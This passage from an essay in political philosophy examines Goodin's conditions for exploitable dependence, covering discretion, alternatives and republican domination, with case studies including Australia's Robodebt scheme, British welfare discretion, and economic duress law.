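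Panitch and Horne could answer that the harm in question is exploitation, not illness, and that Ben simply faces a greater risk of it than Anna. This is true, but exploitation takes two parties, so describing the harm already involves describing the relationship. Their objection does succeed against the idea that vulnerability alone creates duties. It is also stronger against a theory about flourishing than against Goodin, since a drought can stop a farmer from flourishing without anyone having power over him. They accept that vulnerability helps explain a person's private duty not to exploit people in unequal relationships, but deny that it can justify public institutions. Yet Anna and Ben show why vulnerability matters to institutions too, since policymakers who checked only whether people's needs were met would find nothing to fix.

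Panitch and Horne also object that such a theory can't justify health care for everyone. Everyone needs food, but governments give food aid only to people who might otherwise go hungry. By the same reasoning, they argue, a state that wants only to prevent the harms of unmet need should leave the rich and the middle class to buy their own health care. Covering them might win votes for the programme, but that would not give them a right to it. Panitch and Horne acknowledge that Goodin did not intend his theory to extend to universal programmes.

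The charge is right about the rich but overstated about the middle class. An employee with good health insurance through her job is not going without care, but if she couldn't afford to replace the insurance, she might put up with a lot from her employer to keep it. Panitch and Horne say that the *prospect* of an unmet need is enough to trigger the duty, so a theory about dependence covers her even though a theory about deprivation does not. A millionaire who can pay for any treatment does not face that prospect, and the case for including her has to rest on something else, such as equality or the trouble with means tests. Panitch and Horne concede that a theory based purely on need might do better here, but it would prove too much, because if merely having a need were enough, the state would have to feed and clothe everyone as well.

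### How fewer people might come to need help

In *Guarantees*, Schmidtz (1997) finds Goodin's approach static because it treats society as a snapshot in which some people have unmet needs. Schmidtz wants to know how each snapshot turns into the next. Most people do not need their fellow citizens' help, and he thinks the first priority should be to protect whatever makes that so.

Schmidtz's main example is Jane, who knowingly builds a house on a flood plain and doesn't insure it. Her case challenges Goodin's view that how a need arose is irrelevant to the duty to meet it. Schmidtz argues that if Jane is guaranteed other people's money however she came to need it, she has a guaranteed right to exploit *them*. If a dishonest insurance agent had pocketed her premiums, the problem would be different, and a remedy for one problem could make the other worse.

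Jane's case does not fit Goodin's four conditions, since the taxpayers need nothing from her and pay because the law compels them. But she may well be taking unfair advantage of them, in which case the conditions don't cover every form of exploitation. The conditions also don't require anyone to accept her gamble. A law that made owners on flood plains buy insurance would protect Jane after a flood and charge her for the risk beforehand, and no official would have to judge whether she deserved help.

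Schmidtz also caught a mistake about how far welfare discourages work. Goodin wrote that recipients reduce their labour by only about 4.8%, but two pages earlier he had given 4.8% as the reduction relative to the hours of *all* American workers. If recipients made up a tenth of the workforce, Schmidtz calculates, they would have to be working about 48% less. He uses a tenth only for illustration, so 48% is not an estimate, but Goodin can't use his figure to show that the effect on recipients is small. But fewer hours are not always a bad sign on Goodin's own terms, because some recipients may be working less now that they can refuse an employer who mistreats them.

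Schmidtz offers a better model in friendly societies, which were mutual-aid clubs that workers ran. In Australia in the 1830s and 1840s, private doctors sometimes charged more than ten shillings a visit. By 1869, friendly societies were offering members a doctor's services for ten shillings a year. Patients could also choose among several kinds of provider, so none could dictate terms.

The members of these clubs needed doctors as much as anyone, but they no longer needed charity to pay for one. Schmidtz says that supporting oneself means living on one's earnings, however many other people that involves, and doesn't require living like Robinson Crusoe. His strategy therefore leaves most needs in place and changes whom people rely on to meet them. Shapiro (1999), in *Welfare Cases*, a broadly sympathetic review of the book Schmidtz wrote with Goodin, finds no real guidance there on how to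 revive mutual aid for the chronically poor. Shapiro also thinks the case against the welfare state relies too heavily on the failures of the American one, when at least some European versions seem to have worked better.

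## Discretion: who may withhold support, and on what terms

Discretion is the provider's ability to grant a resource, withhold it or attach terms to it without breaking an enforceable rule. This condition separates Ben from Anna, because his patron has discretion while the clerk who handles her pension has very little.

But the clerk is only one of the people who affect whether Anna's money arrives. Suppose the patron goes abroad and hires an agent, with written orders to pay Ben on the first of every month. The agent has no more discretion than Anna's clerk, but Ben is no safer than before, because the patron can change the orders with a phone call or stop putting money in the account. Discretion can sit in at least four places:

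- **The official who decides a case.** She may have to judge whether a claimant is too ill to work, or has looked hard enough for a job.
- **The agency that interprets the rule.** Its managers tell officials what counts as income, what evidence to ask for and what to do when a claimant doesn't reply.
- **The body that can change the rule.** For a public benefit this is usually a legislature, and for a foundation or a company it is the board or the owner.
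- **The party that controls the money.** A finance ministry can leave a rule alone but cut the staff who process claims, and a donor can stop giving.

The patron controls all four himself, whereas in Anna's case different people control them. The legislature normally has to act in public and change the pension for everyone in her position. Much of her security comes from this division of control, because nobody who might want a favour from her can stop her pension on their own.

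### Families, charities and the state

Goodin held that families must have discretion over what they give, while the administrators of welfare rights need not have it. It is less certain that charities must have it. A charity could bind itself by deed to pay everyone who passed a published test, and a court could hold its trustees to that. The charity would then resemble a small private welfare agency. But its donors would still decide each year whether to give, so the discretion would have moved from the trustees to the donors.

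State support has often been as discretionary as charity. Bradshaw (1979), in *Legalism and discretion*, describes British social policy as moving away from discretion, or individual judgment, and towards "legalism", the allocation of benefits by legal rules and precedent. Until the Second World War, poor law guardians and the officials of the Unemployment Assistance Board mostly judged how deserving each applicant was, much as charities did, and would not have thought that the people they helped had rights. The welfare statutes of the late 1940s aimed to turn these applicants into citizens with a legal claim. So Goodin's "need not" is true of states that have passed and enforce laws of this kind, but a state can support people for centuries without them.

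### Rules and case-by-case judgment

The best argument for discretion is that no set of rules can anticipate everyone's circumstances. Britain debated this in the 1970s over supplementary benefit, a means-tested payment on which about one person in thirteen wholly or partly depended. The scheme had standard rates, and officials could add money for exceptional needs. Richard Titmuss, a scholar of social policy and vice chairman of the commission that ran the scheme, defended these additions and attacked the "pathology of legalism". He thought a universal scheme of rights could work with precise, inflexible rules only if officials could exercise "flexible individualised justice" elsewhere in the system. Olive Stevenson, who wrote a book about the scheme, warned of a new kind of injustice in which no rule fits a claimant's case.

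If a fire destroys a family's bedding and the rules pay for furniture but do not mention bedding, an official with discretion could help the family the same afternoon. Without discretion, the official could only suggest that they write to their member of parliament. Discretion also lets officials show mercy, for example by overlooking a missed deadline because the claimant was in hospital.

The case against discretion is that officials can use it to control people. Bradshaw reports that Louisiana cut off aid to mothers who had an illegitimate child, and that some American states demanded loyalty oaths from recipients. In Britain, officials could stop a single mother's benefit without a hearing if they judged that she was living with a man as his wife. Even honest officials could favour some families over others, because hundreds of officers with different values decided who deserved an extra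 payment. Two families in the same situation could easily get different answers.

Secrecy made this worse. The Official Secrets Act covered the internal manual for supplementary benefit, so at first claimants had to ask for help without knowing what they could get or on what grounds. Others did not ask at all. Titmuss himself complained that many means-tested programmes made people feel shame or guilt about using them. Bradshaw cites a finding that half of the council tenants whom Edinburgh evicted for rent arrears had been eligible for a rent rebate they were not claiming. Some probably didn't know about rebates, since councils did little to advertise them, so we can't tell from this figure how many people were afraid to ask.

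Discretion to add to a payment is less dangerous than discretion to take it away. A claimant who is guaranteed a standard rate that covers her needs has little to fear from an official who hands out extras. In Britain the standard rate often fell short. Bradshaw describes claimants who were desperate to supplement it, and by the late 1970s more than a third of claimants were getting additions each year, so the extras had become part of what people lived on. David Donnison, who chaired the commission, concluded that it could not go on deciding additions one by one and should give up trying to match its payments to "the infinite variety of human needs".

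The American lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis guessed that about nine-tenths of the injustice in his country's legal system came from discretion and a tenth from rules. He still considered discretion essential for fitting justice to individuals. He proposed limiting it through clearer standards in statutes, open rule-making by agencies, fairer tribunals and easier access to the courts. This seems the right approach for anyone who accepts Goodin's analysis. Officials could still help the family with the burnt bedding, but nobody's basic income would depend on an official's opinion of them.

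### When a rule moves the decision elsewhere

A rule can require authorities to help people in need but still let them withhold help by deciding who counts as in need. Bradshaw gives the example of the Chronically Sick and Disabled Persons Act, which required British local authorities to trace disabled people in their area and provide services to those in need. Two associations of local authorities then advised their members on when to supply a telephone. The disabled person had to be unable to leave home, at risk when left alone, and without family or friends within reach. They also had to be able to use a telephone, know somebody to ring, and be unable to pay for the telephone themselves.

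Parliament had obliged councils to meet needs but had left them the discretion to decide what counted as a need. A council that admitted a need and then refused to help might have to defend the refusal in court, so it had good reason not to admit the need.

Funding decisions can have the same effect. Bradshaw points out that a right to health care according to medical need depends on a doctor's judgment and on whether the facilities exist. A government that funds too few facilities can limit care without turning away any particular patient.

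Anna's pension is safer than this because her age and her contributions are matters of record. A benefit for people who are "unable to work" or "available for work" can't be as mechanical, because somebody has to judge whether those words apply to a person. Yet a precise rule can also fail to protect people, as happened in Australia, where the rule for the incomes of people on benefits left almost nothing to judgment.

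### Robodebt

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's fortnightly benefit depended on their actual income in that fortnight. The Australian government disregarded this rule from 2015 to 2019 in a debt-recovery scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared the earnings that claimants declared with what employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, so compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. They read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay details. The Commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, explains how Robodebt replaced most of this work:

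1. Software compared the employer's figure with the income the claimant had declared.
2. If they differed, the department told the claimant to go online and explain why.
3. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year.
4. Where the average for a fortnight was too high for the benefit she had received, the department assumed that it had overpaid her and raised a debt.

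Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, $26,000 in total, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefits. Her benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150. (The figures are invented, and the real rules were more complicated.) She earned nothing while she was on benefits, so she owes nothing. But averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, which implies an overpayment of 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 in each fortnight on benefits, or $5,525 over the 13 fortnights. The department also added a 10% penalty to its debts, which would bring the demand to about $6,078.

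Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but the departments' own data showed that this was not true of most people on benefits. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and to write off debts of A$1.751 billion.

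The scheme was unlawful because the Act required actual fortnightly income, and an average can't by itself show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The department also made claimants disprove debts it had never proved. Some demands went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. The penalty required evidence that the claimant had failed to report a change in income, and the department usually had none.

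The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in July 2023 that averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the Act. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation, and that in February 2015 officials told two ministers the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

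### Who decided, once software did the work

Robodebt took most decisions away from compliance officers. An officer who saw from the file that a student had worked only until December could have closed the case, but under Robodebt nobody looked at most files. The system's designers instead decided in advance, for hundreds of thousands of claimants, to treat an employer's figure as sufficient proof and a claimant's silence as a reason to use the average. They also left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

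Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the designers could have expected the rule about silence to apply to the majority. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system. It was sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as its officers had once reviewed in a year. A mistake in the design affected everyone whose pay varied, many more people than a single harsh compliance officer could harm.

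Ministers and senior officials also had discretion over whether to keep the system. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers attacked the critics instead, and averaging continued for nearly three more years.

Robodebt fits the definition of exploitation fairly well, though it looks quite different from Ben's relationship with his patron, since no claimant had to flatter anyone or do a weekend's unpaid work. The scheme was the largest part of a package from which the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. According to the Commission, some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they were in no position, practically or psychologically, to prove they did not owe it. The government gained from their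 inability to defend themselves, whether or not any official thought of it that way.

### A right that people can't enforce in time

A provider has *legal* discretion when the rules leave the choice to it. The department had no legal discretion to average incomes, but it had *practical* discretion, because it could break the rule for years before anyone managed to stop it. Practical discretion can be as dangerous as legal discretion for a person who needs the money this month.

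Australian claimants had strong formal protections. They could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was free and informal in social security cases. But the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so it was very hard for claimants to know what to challenge. The department could also take the money out of a claimant's current benefits or tax refund without suing her, so she had to begin any case herself.

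Carney, a former member of the tribunal, calculates that only about one wrong debt in 2,000 reached it, or roughly 400 of 794,000. Some tribunal members set debts aside on the grounds that an average proved nothing. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, and since the lower level did not publish its decisions, other claimants had little chance of hearing about them. Even if the department had lost all 400 cases and corrected only those, it would have kept 99.95% of the debts.

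Outside solicitors advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but the departments left the advice in draft and did not act on it. When a claimant named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a ruling. It took a second court case, Amato, and advice from the Solicitor-General to make the government stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019.

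Compensation took much longer. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved $475 million for about 125,000 people in June 2026, an average of $3,800 each. This was more than ten years after the pilots, although the claimants had a right to a correct payment the whole time.

Practical discretion therefore depends partly on the dependent's need. The retired surgeon who draws a state pension on top of his investments could hire a lawyer and wait three years for a ruling. Anna would have lost her flat by then, and a later refund would not get it back. A provider that knows this can expect people like Anna to settle or pay.

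Faster appeals would help, but the figure of one in 2,000 suggests that they can't be enough. Carney sees value in the power of Australia's new tribunal to refer systemic problems to departments, which have three months to report on what they have done, but nothing guarantees that they will fix the problems. The tribunal also did not detect the next illegality, in which another department automatically cancelled unemployment payments in ways that did not match the legislation. That department eventually paused the cancellations itself.

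The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. An auditor with real powers seems more promising than another route of appeal, because it could examine the method without waiting for a claimant to understand her debt notice and feel confident enough to contest it. The government has rejected the Commission's recommendation to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information law. Carney warns that the details of a future scheme could stay secret in the same way.

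### Changing the rule afterwards

The government could have asked Parliament to legalise averaging. The Commission noted that this would have retrospectively changed the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and was certain that Parliament and the public would have resisted. But Parliament did something similar for another practice in 2025.

Income apportionment was an older way of calculating debts, used from the early 1990s until December 2020. AAP's *Relief at hand for unlawful social service debt victims* explains that it assumed an income for each fortnight when a person's pay did not line up with her reporting period. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025), it may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by about 3 million people and worth $4.4 billion in total. The practice was generally unlawful, but Parliament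 validated it retrospectively in December 2025, as the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* records. The Department of Social Services states that the validation reaches back to July 1, 1991.

AAP reported that the government expected to waive 1.2 million debts and offer payments of up to $600. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* adds that the same bill gave officials wider scope to waive debts in special circumstances, which is the kind of discretion Titmuss wanted. This was much better treatment than Robodebt's victims got at first. Still, a person who could have shown that her debt had no legal basis now generally has to rely on a waiver or a payment whose terms Parliament set. A tribunal that can hold officials to the law can't stop a legislature from changing that law retrospectively, at least without a constitutional guarantee.

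The same thing happened in the earlier welfare rights movement. Court victories took discretion away from officials, but the people who controlled the rules or the budget then used their own discretion to limit the gains. In a 1973 case, an English court held that officials had wrongly restricted extra heating allowances, and thousands more claimants received them until policymakers changed the legislation. After American lawyers won cases in the Supreme Court, some states obeyed the letter of the rulings but cut benefits to save money.

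A universal basic income would leave officials with very little to decide. Cockburn says that removing discretion from its distribution would reduce the immediate power of both administrators and legislators. This is convincing for administrators. Legislators would lose the power to single out groups as undeserving through the small print, but they could still cut the payment for everyone. They would find it hard to use that power to get a private favour from one recipient, as a patron might, but could more easily use it to put pressure on all recipients together, for example by suggesting before an election that the payment depends on the result.

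## Alternatives: when another source counts as a way out

Goodin's third condition explains why few people are at a grocer's mercy, even though almost nobody grows all their own food. The dependent must rely on "some particular superordinate", in the wording quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most shoppers can go to another shop. Adam Smith made a similar point about income in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is a little obliged to all of them, but not absolutely dependent on any one. Unlike Ben, who has only his patron, the tradesman can afford to lose a customer who asks for a weekend's unpaid work.

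Counting providers is a poor way to tell whether someone has an alternative, though. An alternative has to meet the same need, be available in time, be easy to switch to and be outside the first provider's control. Suppose Ben's cousin offers to help. Free dinners wouldn't pay his rent. A spare room from September would come too late if the landlord wants his money on Friday. If the room were 500 miles away, Ben would have to leave his friends and his doctor to take it. And if the cousin lives on the same patron's money, Ben may lose the room when he loses the money for his rent.

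Courts have decided similar questions in economic duress cases, where someone tries to get out of a contract made under improper financial pressure. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) reports that American courts have accepted refinancing with another lender, further negotiation and a lawsuit as reasonable alternatives to giving in. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), however, a supplier demanded higher prices and threatened to stop deliveries that its customer needed for a government contract. New York's highest court found that the customer had no reasonable alternative, because a delay would have put that contract at risk.

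A lawsuit is often a doubtful alternative, as the victims of Robodebt found. Kiener and Patterson accept that a legal remedy is inadequate if a business would fail while waiting for it. They also expect less of an hourly worker who can't afford a lawyer than of an executive who has one.

### The cost of leaving

The political theorist Frank Lovett measures a person's dependency on a relationship by how much worse off she would be if she left it. On this definition, dependency comes in degrees and can be high even where there are plenty of other providers.

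In the earlier numerical example, a household that could replace its $30,000 with $28,000 from elsewhere would accept demands of up to $1,000. This assumed it could switch immediately and at no cost. Suppose instead that the new source takes three months to start paying, that moving costs $3,000, and that the household has no other income in the meantime. In the first year it would receive $21,000 and spend $3,000 on the move, leaving $18,000, which is $12,000 less than before.

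If the household has enough savings to stay at its floor of $1,250 a month while it waits, the largest demand it would accept is half the loss, or $6,000. Without savings, it would spend three months below the floor, where each lost dollar counts three times. This raises the weighted loss to $19,500 and the largest demand it would accept to $9,750. The alternative still pays $28,000 a year, but the provider has nearly ten times as much leverage as in the original example.

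George McNeill, a nineteenth-century American labour organiser, thought that workers needed savings of about this size. He told a congressional inquiry that a man who was not "at least two or three months" away from starvation was in no condition to make a contract. Gourevitch (2015) quotes him in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth*, a history of the ideas of the Knights of Labor, then the largest workers' organisation in the United States.

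Providers can also deliberately make it harder to leave. In 1887, employers paid sugar workers in Louisiana 50 cents a day in pasteboard tickets that they could spend only at overpriced plantation stores. A worker could legally leave for another plantation, but he couldn't save tickets to live on until his new employer paid him. Gourevitch says the sole purpose of such tickets was to bind workers to one employer.

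The Knights tried to use the planters' dependence against them. Cane has to be cut quickly or the frost destroys it, so for a few weeks a year the planters badly needed their workers. Thousands of workers went on strike that November. The planters had threatened to replace them with convicts, who would have given the planters an alternative source of labor. The state militia broke the strike, and white vigilantes massacred strikers and their families in the town of Thibodaux.

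### How good an alternative has to be

An alternative can be worse than the present arrangement and still be acceptable. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (Bryan 2022) examines a test proposed by the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, under which an option is not an acceptable alternative if it is both worse than the present one and particularly bad. The household's $28,000 source passes, at least if switching is easy, because it is worse but not particularly bad.

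Like Colton, Cohen weighted possible outcomes by their probability. Bryan points out that this is hard to do in practice. It isn't obvious, for example, how to count the risk of sexual harassment in a new job. Cohen also never said how bad "particularly bad" is. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti suggests that an option is unacceptable if it means sacrificing a basic need. This threshold suits Goodin's analysis because his second condition is already about need.

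Tom O'Shea, another critic Bryan discusses, asks about a worker who could live on wealthy relatives for a while instead of taking a job. The worker would exchange an employer for a patron, but the relatives' offer is still worth having. Neither the employer nor the relatives can push him very far if he can turn to the other, provided that both are unlikely to turn him away at the same time.

### Free to leave any employer, but not all of them

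Cohen's test has an awkward result when two options are equally bad. Suppose a town has two equally harsh employers. Under the test, a worker there has an acceptable alternative to each, because neither is worse than the other. So she is not forced to work for either one in particular, even though she has to work for one of them.

The main objection to Goodin's third condition is that a worker can depend on employers without depending on any particular one. Gourevitch traces this objection to the "labor republicans" of the nineteenth century, who thought that working for wages was incompatible with the independence citizens of a republic should have. They noticed that a worker, unlike a merchant, can't wait for a better offer, because he has to eat. They also compared the wage earner with the self-employed artisan of fifty years earlier, who could feed his family with his own tools. Gourevitch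 calls the worker's dependence "structural" because he owned no productive property and so relied on "some employer or another" for a job. If exploitation requires reliance on one particular provider, Goodin's list leaves this worker out.

Cohen argued that workers under capitalism are individually free to escape, as some do by saving enough to open a shop, but collectively unfree, because there are only a few ways out. He compared them to ten people in a locked room with one key, which only one person can use to get out. Each of them is free to leave as long as none of the others does, but at least nine will stay in the room whatever happens.

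The story is a useful warning for policy, because a cousin's spare room may be an alternative for Ben but can't house a million people in his position. However, the story does not show that anybody can exploit the nine who stay behind. Employers could do so only if they could impose bad terms on people who can choose between employers.

Many theorists think competition stops employers from imposing their will on workers. Icelliler, in *Labor Organizing and Economic Non-Domination*, groups Lovett with Philip Pettit and Robert Taylor as writers who rely on the individual's ability to leave. On Taylor's view, as Bryan describes it, no employer in a competitive market can impose its will, because workers can easily go elsewhere. Taylor would support competition and workers' ability to leave with strict antitrust policy and a grant of capital to every citizen. Workers could also pool their grants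 to start their own firms instead of working for an employer.

Competition prevents one employer from offering much worse terms than the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that the going terms are good. Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, imagines a woman at the bottom of a pit in the desert. One passer-by offers to pull her out if she works for him for the rest of her life at $2 a day. A second offers the same deal at $1 a day, and she accepts the first offer. Vrousalis holds that her rescuer exploits her, even though she benefits from the deal and could have refused either offer.

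Neither Goodin's list nor Cohen's test gives a convincing result in her case. Goodin's list implies that she is not open to exploitation, because she doesn't depend on a particular rescuer. Cohen's test suggests that she has no acceptable alternative to the $2 offer, because $1 is both worse and very bad. But if the second passer-by also offered $2, she would have an acceptable alternative without being any better off.

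A defender of competition could say that the bidding in this story stops too early. If her work is worth $50 a day, the second passer-by should offer $3, the first $4, and so on until she gets most of the gain. This is a good answer when there are two ropes and one person in a pit. But if a hundred people were in pits, they would have to bid against one another, and the wage might never rise above $2. Marxists make a similar claim about real labour markets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that capitalists can pay exploitative wages because the employed have to compete with a "reserve army" of the unemployed.

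So it seems better to read the third condition as the lack of any other source on decent terms. This departs from Goodin's wording but keeps his reason for it: people with nowhere better to go can't easily refuse. Depending on a whole class of providers is still different from depending on one of them. If jobs are plentiful, an employer can't make a worker keep quiet about something she saw, because she can earn the same from another employer who doesn't care whether she talks. She may still suffer from low wages and long hours, but she isn't subject to one person's whims. If a new job takes six months to find, she is exposed to her employer's whims as well as the poor conditions.

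### Many providers that act as one

Competition gives less protection when providers don't set their terms independently. Suppose every landlord in a city turns away tenants who have no credit record. If each landlord chose this rule separately, one with empty flats could make money by relaxing it, so competition might solve the problem in time. But if the landlords agreed on the rule, or their insurers require it, a tenant with no credit record could apply to a hundred of them and be refused each time.

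Providers may also share a supplier. Five bakeries might buy their flour from one mill, or five AI services might run on one company's model. A customer can leave any baker who treats him badly. The mill doesn't know him, so it can hardly ask him for a private favour, but it can raise the price of bread for the whole town. Goodin's third condition then holds between the town and the mill, but not between any customer and any baker.

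A shared blacklist is the most dangerous arrangement for an individual. Gourevitch reports the labour republicans' complaint that American law let employers keep blacklists but prevented workers from organising boycotts. If fifty employers refuse to hire anyone on the same list, a worker who offends one of them can't work for any of them. Each employer then has about as much power over him as if it were the only one in town. An employer could ignore the list to hire a good worker cheaply, so a blacklist lasts only if employers mostly stick to it, but the worker may go hungry before any of them hires him.

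If the household in the numerical example were blacklisted as soon as it refused a demand, it would lose its $28,000 alternative and be back at the starting point, even though other providers were still paying everyone else as usual. The alternatives that protect a dependent are those that would remain after a refusal, and there may be far fewer of them than before.

A basic income would continue after a refusal of this kind, because no employer could take it away. But in *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013), Gourevitch disputes the view that labour is free once a basic income gives everyone the ability to quit. Cockburn reports Gourevitch's later argument that people who no longer needed wages would still depend on employers for the goods found in work itself. Bryan similarly argues that someone with acceptable alternatives to a job may still need other people's permission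 or cooperation to do productive work at all.

This may well be a loss of freedom. But it makes people exploitable in Goodin's sense only if satisfying work is a need, rather than something they want very much, like the niece's skiing holidays. If it is a need, cash alone does not meet it, and the basic income fails as an alternative just as the cousin's dinners did. A sufficient basic income would still cover food and rent, so people could refuse all employers at once, but they would then depend on whoever paid it.

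### The surgeon, the boat owner and the law of duress

Someone can have no alternative and still be treated fairly. Suppose a patient with a burst appendix is in a remote town whose only surgeon charges the usual fee, while a drowning man's only possible rescuer is a boat owner who demands everything the man owns. Neither the patient nor the drowning man can refuse, but only the boat owner takes unfair advantage. The philosopher Stanley Benn's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, distinguishes the cases because it counts an exchange as exploitative only if the exploited party both has no reasonable alternative and pays a price out of proportion to what he gets.

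The patient's lack of alternatives does matter, because it removes his protection against a worse deal. In a city with ten surgeons, one who tripled her fee would lose patients. In the remote town, only the law or the surgeon's conscience keeps the fee down. (Whether the patient has a complaint even while the fee stays fair is a separate question.)

Alternatives also help show what a fair price is, since the obvious comparison is what patients pay where they have a choice. But the comparison is less reliable when the alternatives are poor. In Vrousalis's pit, $2 would look generous next to the rival offer of $1.

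Kiener and Patterson reach a similar conclusion about contract law, arguing that having limited alternatives does not in itself amount to duress. American courts usually find economic duress only when a threat or other act by the defendant was improper and left the victim with no reasonable alternative. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), a court upheld the sale of a painting whose owners had sold it to secure their own safety. Their circumstances were oppressive, but the buyer had not caused the duress.

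The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave a good reason for this rule. People hope not to get cancer, but if they get it, they want to be able to give valid consent to surgery. If desperation alone made agreements void, desperate people could not make binding ones, and many who might help them on fair terms would stay away.

How the pressure is applied matters too. In two cases from Tom Dougherty, a customer demands entry to the VIP area of a nightclub that is short of money. In the first he threatens to stop coming, and in the second he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000 in profit, so the owner is under the same pressure and has the same options. But the customer has a right to stop coming and no right to spread the rumours. Dougherty thinks the owner's consent is valid in the first case and invalid in the second, and Kiener and Patterson agree.

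Their own theory is that a party who obtains consent by wronging someone loses the standing to hold that person to the agreement. What counts as a wrong depends on the relationship. Two companies may bargain hard with each other. An employer may dismiss people for business reasons, but may not threaten dismissal to make an employee give up unrelated legal claims.

Kiener and Patterson go further and deny that duress always requires the lack of a reasonable alternative. In their example, a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying would be about as harmful as missing the deadline, so refusing would be reasonable. Kiener and Patterson still consider the supplier's conduct coercive, and they explain why using Joel Feinberg's distinction between coercive pressure, which is the harm of refusing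 minus the harm of complying, and coercive burden, which is the sum of the two.

This distinction matters for the household in the numerical example, whose expected cost of refusing is $15,000 at the starting point. A demand for $1,000 therefore creates pressure of $14,000 and a burden of $16,000, while a demand for $14,000 creates pressure of $1,000 and a burden of $29,000. A court that asked only how unreasonable it would be to refuse would find the larger demand easier to excuse.

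The example of the machine part also creates a difficulty for Kiener and Patterson. The supplier did not cause the breakdown, and they mention no contract that obliged it to sell at the old price. If its demand is wrong, that must be largely because it took advantage of the manufacturer's lack of time and of other suppliers to get the money. Limited alternatives don't amount to duress, then, but they are part of why the supplier's conduct is wrong. This fits Goodin's list, which covers when a dependency is *exploitable*, not when someone has exploited it.

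In any case, the law of duress is a limited remedy for people in Ben's position, because it deals with one agreement at a time. If a court released Ben from a written agreement to work a weekend unpaid, he would still need next month's rent from the same patron.

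## Dependence on a provider who behaves well

Ben's dependence meets all four of Goodin's conditions, but his patron has never taken advantage of it, and it isn't obvious that Ben has anything to complain about.

Goodin's analysis implies that Ben is at risk of exploitation but that nobody has exploited him yet. Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett, who belong to the republican tradition in political theory, named after the Roman Republic, think that power like the patron's already makes people less free. Nicholas Vrousalis takes a middle position, that power becomes domination only when somebody takes advantage of it.

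### A risk to guard against

A patron who pays reliably and asks for nothing fulfils his duty to protect Ben, so Goodin has no reason to blame him for having power. The case for public action doesn't depend on blaming him, because the welfare state that Goodin defends protects needy people against the *risk* of exploitation, which exists before anyone has taken advantage of them.

On this view, Ben's position is bad because the patron may take advantage of him. If it were certain that the patron never would, there would be nothing left to guard against, but republicans think something would still be wrong.

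### Unchecked power as a loss of freedom

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free to make a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to voluntarily interfere in it. Interference includes physically preventing a choice, penalising it or threatening to, and deceiving someone about her options. Controls on a person who could interfere have to protect her whatever she wants to do and whatever he wants her to do, so his being too kind to interfere doesn't count as control.

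Lovett and Pettit's examples are slavery in the American South and nineteenth-century marriage. The wife of a kind husband might do as she pleased, but only with his permission and only while he stayed kind. They accept that she may be better off than the wife of a cruel man, but hold that both wives are dominated in the same sense. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney, who said that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". Pettit uses the same reasoning against the benevolent despot. If good results were enough to justify political power, a well-disposed dictator would be a legitimate ruler, which republicans have long thought absurd.

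This doesn't make the kind husband a villain. Lovett and Pettit point out that other people helped sustain these institutions. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped to maintain slavery, and employers who refused to hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. Domination is therefore a bad condition that many people may be responsible for. This makes republicans closer to Goodin than their vocabulary suggests, since both can criticise Ben's arrangement without criticising his patron, though they disagree about whether Ben has already lost something.

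Ben's case fits the republican definition less well than a wife's does. The law allowed a husband to use force, whereas the patron can only stop giving. If the patron stopped because Ben refused to work a weekend, he would be penalising that refusal, which is interference. If he stopped because he was bored of giving money away, he would ruin Ben without interfering in any particular choice. Goodin's duty to protect covers both cases, so it seems the better guide to what Ben should worry about.

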